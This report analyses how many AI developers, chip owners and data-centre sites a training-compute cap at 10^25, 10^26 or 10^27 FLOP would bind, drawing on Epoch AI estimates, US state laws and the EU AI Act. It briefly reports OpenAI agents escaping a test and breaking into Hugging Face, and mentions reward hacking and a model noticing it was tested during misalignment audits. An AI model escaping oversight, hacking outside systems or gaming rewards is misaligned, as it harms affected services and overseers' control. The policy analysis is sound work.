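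These figures can change abruptly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, in early November 2026 Epoch cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e in less than a week because it had revised its view of which chips were inside.

Chinese developers have reported large training clusters, but none near the size required. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those chips were as fast on average as the ones at Horinger, the cluster had about 36,000 H100e and would need more than two years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

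The Chinese government could reach 10^27 FLOP much sooner by ordering companies to pool their chips. The country's 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 would in theory be enough for six 100-day runs of that size, but those chips were of many types and in many places, and most were presumably already in use.

How quickly China gains more companies capable of training at 10^27 FLOP depends heavily on US export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, considers a US sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so three million would be enough for ten simultaneous runs at 10^27 FLOP. The Council calculates that China could not produce as much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory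 that AI chips need. Epoch AI finds that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Nine companies could certainly exceed the cap at the end of 2026: the seven large US chip owners, OpenAI and Anthropic. A few Chinese companies and the fastest-growing cloud firms probably could too, which suggests a total of roughly 10 to 15, nearly all American or Chinese.

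### Sites large enough for one run

The largest AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100e in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI. It could perform 10^27 FLOP in 20 days. At least eight other sites appear to have the 290,000 H100e needed to do so in 100 days.

| Site | Known users | H100e | Days to 10^27 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 20 |
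| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 28 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 818,000 | 35 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 38 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 38 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google DeepMind | 637,000 | 45 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | not listed | 490,000 | 59 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 | 64 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Anthropic, G42 | 293,000 | 99 |

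The figures for the top six and Lake Mariner date from October or November. The Wisconsin figure is from spring, and the Nusajaya figure is a June projection for October. Two more sites, Amazon's in Madison, Mississippi, and Google's in New Albany, Ohio, should pass 290,000 before the end of the year if they keep to the schedule Epoch AI expected in June, which would bring the total to eleven. But such schedules do slip. Epoch expected Prometheus to have about a million H100e by October, and it had 770,000 in late November.

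Sites near the threshold could fall on either side of it. Epoch expects most of its estimates for individual sites to be within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so Lake Mariner might have anywhere from 200,000 to 440,000 H100e. Colossus 1, with about 280,000, is not on the list because it would need a few days more than the assumed run length. Changing that length affects the count much more than errors in the estimates do. A year-long run needs only 79,000 H100e, and about 40 sites in Epoch's data should have that many by the end of 2026, including some in China, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The true number is probably higher, since the database misses many sites of that size.

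Each of the five leading developers uses at least one of the nine sites, but the number of sites is a poor guide to the number of developers. OpenAI uses three, while SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, which has enough chips for five separate runs. An inspector there would need to know how many chips the site has and how they are divided among the tenants.

The list also shows which governments would need to cooperate. Eight of the nine sites are in the United States. The ninth is in Nusajaya, near Singapore, and Epoch doesn't name the owner or the user of its chips. Epoch expected the first phase of a Stargate site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates to open in December 2026. With about 250,000 H100e, that site could exceed the cap in 116 days.

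No site that Epoch AI tracks could have completed a 10^27 FLOP run in 100 days until June 2025, when New Carlisle reached about 300,000 H100e. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This trend rests on only ten observations, and when Epoch varied them within their likely errors, the annual growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Until then, the number of sites that can complete such a run in 100 days will probably grow faster than the computing power of the largest site.

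### Training across several sites

A developer doesn't need a site from the table if it can link smaller ones. During training, chips constantly exchange the results of their calculations, so slow connections between sites can leave the chips idle. Training across several campuses is still uncommon, though developers have done it with models smaller than the leading ones.

Google is especially well placed to try. Its sites at Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, just across the Missouri River, have about 140,000 and 160,000 H100e. Together they could do a 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP, though neither could alone. The same is true of Google's sites at Columbus and New Albany in Ohio, which had over 400,000 H100e between them by May.

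Linking sites hardly changes the number of companies that could exceed the cap, because a developer still needs 290,000 H100e in total, but it greatly increases the number of sites to watch. If a developer splits a run evenly across ten sites, each needs only 29,000 H100e, as many as a single site needs for a run of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out such a run, a treaty body would have to watch every site it would watch under a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

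Aguirre's plan covers much smaller clusters, requiring extra verification for any that can perform 10^18 FLOP/s, which Aguirre equates to about 1,000 H100s. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could form up to 20,000 clusters of that size. Inspectors could not visit them all regularly, so each cluster would report its activity to a remote authority and need that authority's permission to keep computing. *Keep the Future Human* suggests that software updates could add many of these controls to existing chips, but that robust versions would require new hardware.

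## A threshold at 10^26 FLOP: US rules and the uncertainty about who has crossed it

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100e for 100 days, and renting them costs about $140 million. President Biden used this threshold in an executive order in 2023 and in an export rule in January 2025, and California and New York have since written it into law. None of these rules forbids any training, but anyone applying them has to work out which developers are above 10^26, so they are a natural place to start counting.

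### Two federal rules that no longer apply

The executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No model then in use had taken nearly that much compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold, and that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took half the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model known to have passed 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month later.

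In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed turning the order into a standing rule with quarterly reports, and estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. The order also applied to anyone with a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, so the estimate includes companies that owned such a cluster but had never trained a model. The number of developers above 10^26 in 2024 was therefore probably much smaller, and xAI may have been the only one.

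The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, applied the same threshold to exports. A company would have needed a licence to send a model's parameters abroad if it had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations and had not published the parameters. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reported that two publicly available models exceeded 10^26 in April 2025 and about 30 exceeded 10^25.

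A count of models is a poor guide to how many companies a rule affects. Kumar and Manning point out that US rules would not apply to a model trained and offered only in China, but might cover a company that modified somebody else's model. Rules can also discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold. An international cap would cover the Chinese models, but one developer would still often account for several of the models counted.

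### State laws

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, presented it in July 2025 as a disclosure duty for the largest AI companies (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

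The revenue test would make little sense in a cap. A start-up with a few billion dollars from investors and no sales could rent 29,000 chips and train a model above 10^26 FLOP, and California would impose lighter requirements on it than on Google. A treaty meant to prevent such models would have to stop the start-up too.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing cost more than $100 million. A run of exactly 10^26 costs about $140 million with 16-bit numbers but about half that with 8-bit numbers, so a developer could have avoided the law by changing the number format. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought its criteria close to California's. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)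 compares the three laws.

There seems to be no official count of the developers these laws cover. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California, in carrying out SB 53, still has to decide which companies should be subject to the rules. Ziosi describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. If the threshold misses a developer, the state therefore loses some of that evidence, whereas a developer missed by a cap could go ahead with the training.

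Developers would also respond differently to a cap than to a reporting rule. Reporting costs little compared with a $140 million training run, so few companies would shrink a run to avoid it. Under a cap, a developer that wanted 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have a strong reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and look for other ways to improve the model. The number of developers now above a reporting threshold therefore shows how many would have to change their plans, but not how much they would lose by doing so.

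In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish blames the law's reliance on 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家. If he is right, some of the models that carried out the attack took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Another possible explanation is the law's definition of a reportable incident, which depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk. A month later OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

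### Models thought to exceed 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to mid-2025, includes only two with training compute estimated above 10^26 FLOP. The estimate for Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch rates it as high-precision because xAI and Elon Musk had made public statements about the hardware and training time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is speculative. Epoch reasons that Opus 4 was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it may well be below the threshold.

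Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so it can't be one of the two models that Kumar and Manning reported in April. The other was probably OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch's later list puts at 6.4 × 10^25. If so, Epoch's revision of a single estimate cut the number of models above 10^26 that spring from two to one.

For newer models the evidence is mostly guesswork.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute, FLOP | Basis |
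| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, high-precision |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2025 | 1.7–3.2 × 10^26 | outside guess of 8–15 times GPT-4 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | 3 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | outside guesses |
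| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2026 | possibly 1.3 × 10^27 | outside guess |

All four developers are American. Meta is not among them, although it has more than enough chips to cross the threshold. The largest Meta model on Epoch's list, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training and stood at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The largest Chinese model on the list, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest from any other country, France's Mistral Large 2, took 2.1 × 10^25. These figures are more than a year old. The cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips that Meituan says it used could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days, so a Chinese developer may have passed that threshold since then without announcing it.

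### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that many of that year's Claude models had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Until then, it was reasonable to assume that every frontier model had used more. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and conceded that publishing this would help competitors, but thought it too important to keep secret (IT之家).

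Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, which he says accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

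Older Claude models show the same pattern. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.5. Their pretraining loss was the same, and Epoch AI puts their training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference within the likely error. Anthropic gained about ten points with roughly constant compute, compared with 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that comparisons between companies are weaker, because companies measure loss on different data and run capability tests with different settings.

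Governor Gavin Newsom had made a similar argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Wiener that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Newsom warned that regulating only the largest models could give a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The disclosure supports him on that point, though the law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold.

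Anthropic's statement may not hold for its strongest released models and does not cover unreleased ones, and these two groups matter most for a cap. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale (机器之心). A cap would apply to that model from the day its training began, whether or not Anthropic ever sold it.

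### How the counting method changes the answer

Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed estimates of Anthropic's training runs, revised them in the thread under backslashN's post. The revision shows how far off an informed outsider's estimates can be. The usual formula for training compute, six times parameters times tokens, is enough to check the revision.

Nesov had thought that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained them on 120 tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. That gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold. Nesov's new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter below the threshold. Both estimates are consistent with what outsiders can observe, such as Anthropic's prices, if one also changes the assumption about how efficiently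 its chips run.

The estimated compute fell fourfold, but the estimated number of chips only halved, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because Nesov also assumed 16-bit rather than 8-bit training. Lower precision hardly changes how many operations a given model needs, but it makes an H100 twice as fast and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips 4.4 times as fast. An inspector who knew only that a Rubin cluster had run for 100 days therefore couldn't tell a run of 10^26 FLOP from one of 4.4 × 10^26. To be safe, the inspector would have to assume the faster format, and many more clusters would then appear able to break the cap.

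Developers may also count later training stages differently. Anthropic's figure and California's definition both include reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task and the training software then adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that succeeded. Writing the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the parameters, so two developers with identical runs could report very different totals if only one of them counted the attempts. Anthropic has not explained whether its figure counts them.

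A cap that left out reinforcement learning would also push developers towards it. Kaplan objects to limits on pretraining loss for this reason, arguing that laboratories would train smaller models and then apply far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with larger and stronger base models behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan considers this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice it was being tested (机器之心).

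It is also becoming harder to say where one training run ends and the next begins. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both continue pretraining their existing models, so several releases may be snapshots of one long run. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it, then continues training it twice, using another 2 × 10^25 FLOP before each new release. The three releases have taken 7, 9 and 11 × 10^25 FLOP in total. The last one breaks a cap of 10^26 if inspectors add up everything since the start, but none does if each continuation counts as a new run. California's definition uses the total, and a treaty would have to do the same, or developers could avoid the cap by training in stages.

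A model's total training compute still leaves out compute spent on other models whose output it learned from. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the output of the larger Mythos 5. If Opus 4.8 itself took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and Mythos 5 took 3 × 10^26, Opus 4.8 would be below a 10^26 cap by California's definition but at nearly four times the cap under Aguirre's rule, which also counts the compute used to train any model that supplied the data.

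### How many developers, owners and sites

A cap at 10^26 FLOP would probably bind about five developers today. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has already passed that level. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic very likely have runs planned above it, even if many of their products fall below it, and Meta probably does too. Each of the five could perform 10^26 FLOP in 10 to 28 days with a sixth of the chips it had in December 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and a few Chinese companies might bring the total to around ten.

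Released models can be a misleading guide to which developers a cap would bind, as Anthropic's case shows. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if it takes only a tenth of that, a cap at 10^26 would block the run.

Far more organisations could exceed the cap than would want to. Based on ownership data, at most 160 owners had enough chips at the end of 2025, and the true number was probably a few dozen. They included Tesla, whose 120,000 H100e could reach 10^26 FLOP in 24 days, and probably several of the larger neoclouds. In China, Alibaba's Zhangbei site could reach it in 22 days and Huawei's Horinger site in 36.

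The number of sites is less certain. A site with 29,000 H100e needs roughly 30 megawatts, and Epoch's database misses many data centres below 100 megawatts. If the world has about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the database covers 46% of them, the other 27 million could fill at most about 930 sites of that size. Adding the 86 sites in the database gives an upper limit of about 1,000. A few hundred seems more plausible, since many chips sit in smaller groups. The sites are also spread across more countries than the developers are. Malaysia, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates all have large enough sites, or should have by the end of the year, but none has a developer known to train at this level.

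The disclosure raises the estimated number of actors with enough hardware to train a model as good as a leading Claude. If such a model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, training it requires 14,500 H100e for 100 days, which cost about $70 million to rent. The chips not held by the seven largest owners could then have equipped about 300 organisations instead of 150. These organisations would also need Anthropic's algorithms, data and reinforcement-learning environments, which it developed with far more computation than any single training run used. But algorithms spread when researchers publish or change employers, and a thief can copy them.

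### Whether the disclosure undermines compute agreements

backslashN's worry concerns a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would share their algorithmic advances publicly. Plan A treats this as safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, many unwatched clusters may already be large enough, or soon will be. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that secret projects are easier than Plan A's authors assumed, so the pause it proposes could not last as long. Publishing the advances would make this worse, because each improvement would also reduce the number of chips a secret project needed.

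Nesov replies that the most dangerous capabilities may still take more compute. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and new improvements in 2026 cut the requirement by a factor of three. A developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more than that to match Fable 5.2. On these numbers, a cap at 10^26 would keep developers from training the strongest models for now.

A fixed cap at 10^26 FLOP could delay a model like Fable 5 for less time than the reply suggests, perhaps a year or two, and only while few people knew how to train one efficiently. The figure for Fable 5 comes from the same kind of reasoning that gave figures about four times too high for the Opus 4 models. Even if it is right, another threefold improvement in efficiency would reduce the requirement to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 9,700 H100e for 100 days.

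Replacing compute with another measure would not remove the difficulty. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a comment by Tenobrus, of the evaluation group METR, that perplexity (a form of pretraining loss) is a much better basis for pacing than compute because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. But a limit based on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 to 137). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) would welcome such a limit but prefer other proposals, partly because developers could manipulate the measure.

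Anthropic wants to keep compute thresholds but lower them. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26 (IT之家). He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, since more efficient training could eventually allow developers to train capable models below 10^25 as well.

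## The European threshold at 10^25 FLOP: about a dozen developers and more each year

The European Union already uses the threshold that Anthropic now recommends. Under its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The act defines systemic risks as those that come only from the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would have stopped OpenAI from training even GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

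### From presumption to enforcement

The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather falls outside the rule, however much compute it took. A cap on all training runs would cover such models too, but this would have made little difference as of mid-2025. Epoch AI looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

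The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to the act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers can know before training ends that they will cross it. They could therefore hardly claim to have exceeded a cap by accident.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A treaty could hardly offer the same appeal, because a cap has to take effect before training, when nobody can examine the model yet.

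The Commission can also apply the label to a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission says it considers evidence such as capability tests and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The EU can therefore cover dangerous models that use little compute, which a cap defined only in FLOP would miss.

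The European Commission says that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or tell it to withdraw the model from the EU market. These powers cover any developer that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. But the owner of a withdrawn model can keep using it elsewhere, so a treaty body would have to be able to stop a training run before it finished.

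### How many providers have come forward

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of developers only as "a handful of companies". The act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, but neither that list nor a count of the notifications since August 2025 appears to be public.

A count of notifications would be hard to compare with outside estimates. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Nearly all the models that outsiders have identified above the threshold are that old, so the Commission could have received few notifications even if every developer had obeyed the law.

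The Commission's first formal requests for information, on 24 August 2026, suggest that the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP is probably well below 30, but they don't narrow it further. The Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about copyright, a duty that applies to general-purpose models of any size. It sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, whom the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, declined to name (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, confirms that developers with systemic-risk models received extra questions.

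Signatures to the EU's Code of Practice are a partial clue to how many developers exceed the threshold. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its safety chapter is meant for developers of systemic-risk models. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and IBM among the American signatories. OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral also signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. The list of signatories is a poor substitute for a count because it leaves out Meta, which has trained models above the threshold, and includes IBM, which isn't known to have done so.

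Overseeing even this small group takes considerable staff. The Commission's AI Office has over 140 employees, more than 40 of them in its safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), which is at least three safety specialists for each of a dozen developers. The office still depends heavily on what the companies tell it. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official complained in March 2026 that larger developers were hesitant to share information. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute.

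### Epoch AI's census

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, which identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. They came from twelve developers in four countries.

| Developer | Home country | Models | Highest estimate, FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
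| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. Inflection, Huawei and Saudi Aramco are on the list only because of models at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 1.2 × 10^25 would exclude them, leaving nine developers in three countries. Inflection may not be covered even at the current threshold, because it reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model. That is enough for Epoch's list, but the European presumption applies only above that figure.

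EU law covers fewer than twelve developers if some of the twelve don't offer their models in Europe. Excluding the three Chinese developers and Saudi Aramco leaves eight, which is closer to the Commission's estimate of a handful. A worldwide cap would bind all twelve if they still want to train at this scale.

Epoch looked for candidates among the leading laboratories' recent releases, the top scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It went through every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware, including Microsoft, and examined other developers more briefly. To find lesser-known models, it searched for any that matched the lowest benchmark score of a model known to be above 10^25 FLOP. It also checked two Chinese leaderboards.

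Epoch estimated compute differently depending on what each developer had disclosed. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 has 340 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, so the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For GPT-4, Epoch used the hardware and the length of the training run. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by a cloud company's rental price. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch placed them above the threshold because of their performance and their developers' resources.

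Epoch did the same for video generators, which have no standard benchmarks. Meta had reported using slightly under 10^25 FLOP for its Movie Gen. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies have ample hardware, so Epoch concluded that their models had probably exceeded the threshold. Kumar and Manning had been unsure whether the European rules would cover video models. The Commission's guidelines, published three months after their paper, generally cover text-to-video models.

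### Estimating compute from test scores

When a developer disclosed too little about a language model, Epoch estimated the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of models whose compute was known. It then found the compute on the curve that matched the undisclosed model's score, and took the median across all available benchmarks. Because newer models perform better for the same compute, Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

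To test the method, Epoch removed a model with known compute from the data, fitted the curves to the others and estimated the missing figure. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth below the European threshold, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 1.5 × 10^25, 50% above the threshold. An official who had only the scores would have wrongly expected a notification from Alibaba or, under a cap at the same level, wrongly suspected a violation.

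The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. They were too high in five of Epoch's seven tests. Two of those five errors wrongly put a model above 10^25 FLOP, and no error wrongly put one below it. Seven tests are very few, but they suggest that the census is more likely to include models wrongly than to omit them wrongly. For example, Claude 3 Opus has a benchmark-based estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is 2.2 times too high, the model took 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't belong on the list. Anthropic would still belong there because of its other models, so such errors change the number of models much more than the number of developers.

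Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't rule out. They include some whose training compute could exceed the threshold, and others that rank suspiciously high and come from developers with plenty of chips. If all 22 were above the threshold, the total would be 55. For a reporting rule, the Commission can resolve such cases by asking the developer. An inspector enforcing a cap would need records of the chips and the training run, because a developer that had broken the cap would have a strong reason to lie.

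Benchmark scores will become less useful for estimating training compute as training gets more efficient. Epoch had already stopped using them for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. It also excluded reasoning models, which gain much of their performance from computing longer on each answer. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models also makes a developer's hardware a weaker guide to the size of its training runs.

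### Models the census leaves out

Epoch counts only models that the public knows about, including Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta had described. The count would miss an internal model that a company never mentions or a model that a defence ministry trained in secret. The European definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. A cap would apply to all the models that the count and the definition leave out.

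The census may overstate the number of large training runs. Epoch thinks o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI trained them by continuing from an existing model, the 33 models came from fewer than 33 separate large runs.

Epoch doesn't count modified versions of a model separately, which matters for models that anyone can download. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If a cap counted that original training toward every modified version, a university that fine-tuned the model on eight chips for an afternoon would be in breach. The number of developers bound by the cap could then rise from about a dozen to hundreds or more.

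The Commission faced the same difficulty and proposed a minimum size for modifications. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, under a 2025 draft of the Commission's guidelines, a company that used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify a model would take on the duties for systemic risk. The AI Office knew of no company that had done so. A modification of that size needs about 970 H100s for 100 days, which would cost around $4.6 million to rent. A treaty would need a similar exemption for small changes, but the limit would have to apply to the sum of all modifications. Otherwise, a developer could repeatedly add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to an existing model.

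### Developers since mid-2025

The count of twelve developers is about eighteen months old. Alibaba has almost certainly passed the threshold since then. Its Qwen-2.5 72B was close in 2024, and its site at Zhangbei could now perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days. Meituan's cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips would take about eight days. Microsoft and Amazon both develop models and own far more hardware than a run of this size requires. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024 and may no longer train large models.

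With those changes, the count is 15 developers. Others have probably crossed the threshold with little notice, particularly in China, so 15 to 25 is a reasonable estimate for December 2026. South Korea is a likely fifth home country. Its government procured 6,120 of Nvidia's B200 chips for clusters that NHN Cloud operates and another 2,040 for the internet company Kakao, according to the State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*. South Korean companies have bought more themselves.

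The number of models is growing faster than the number of developers. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, and Kumar and Manning expect well over a hundred by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues had recommended using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but Epoch's count was already above that range when the obligations took effect.

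The EU can respond by raising the threshold, as the act's preamble anticipates. The European Commission planned to discuss a change with member states in September 2025, MLex reported, but had not committed to one by April 2026. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. Raising the threshold saves regulators work on models that are no longer exceptional. Raising a treaty's cap would be much harder to justify, because it would permit models the treaty was written to prevent.

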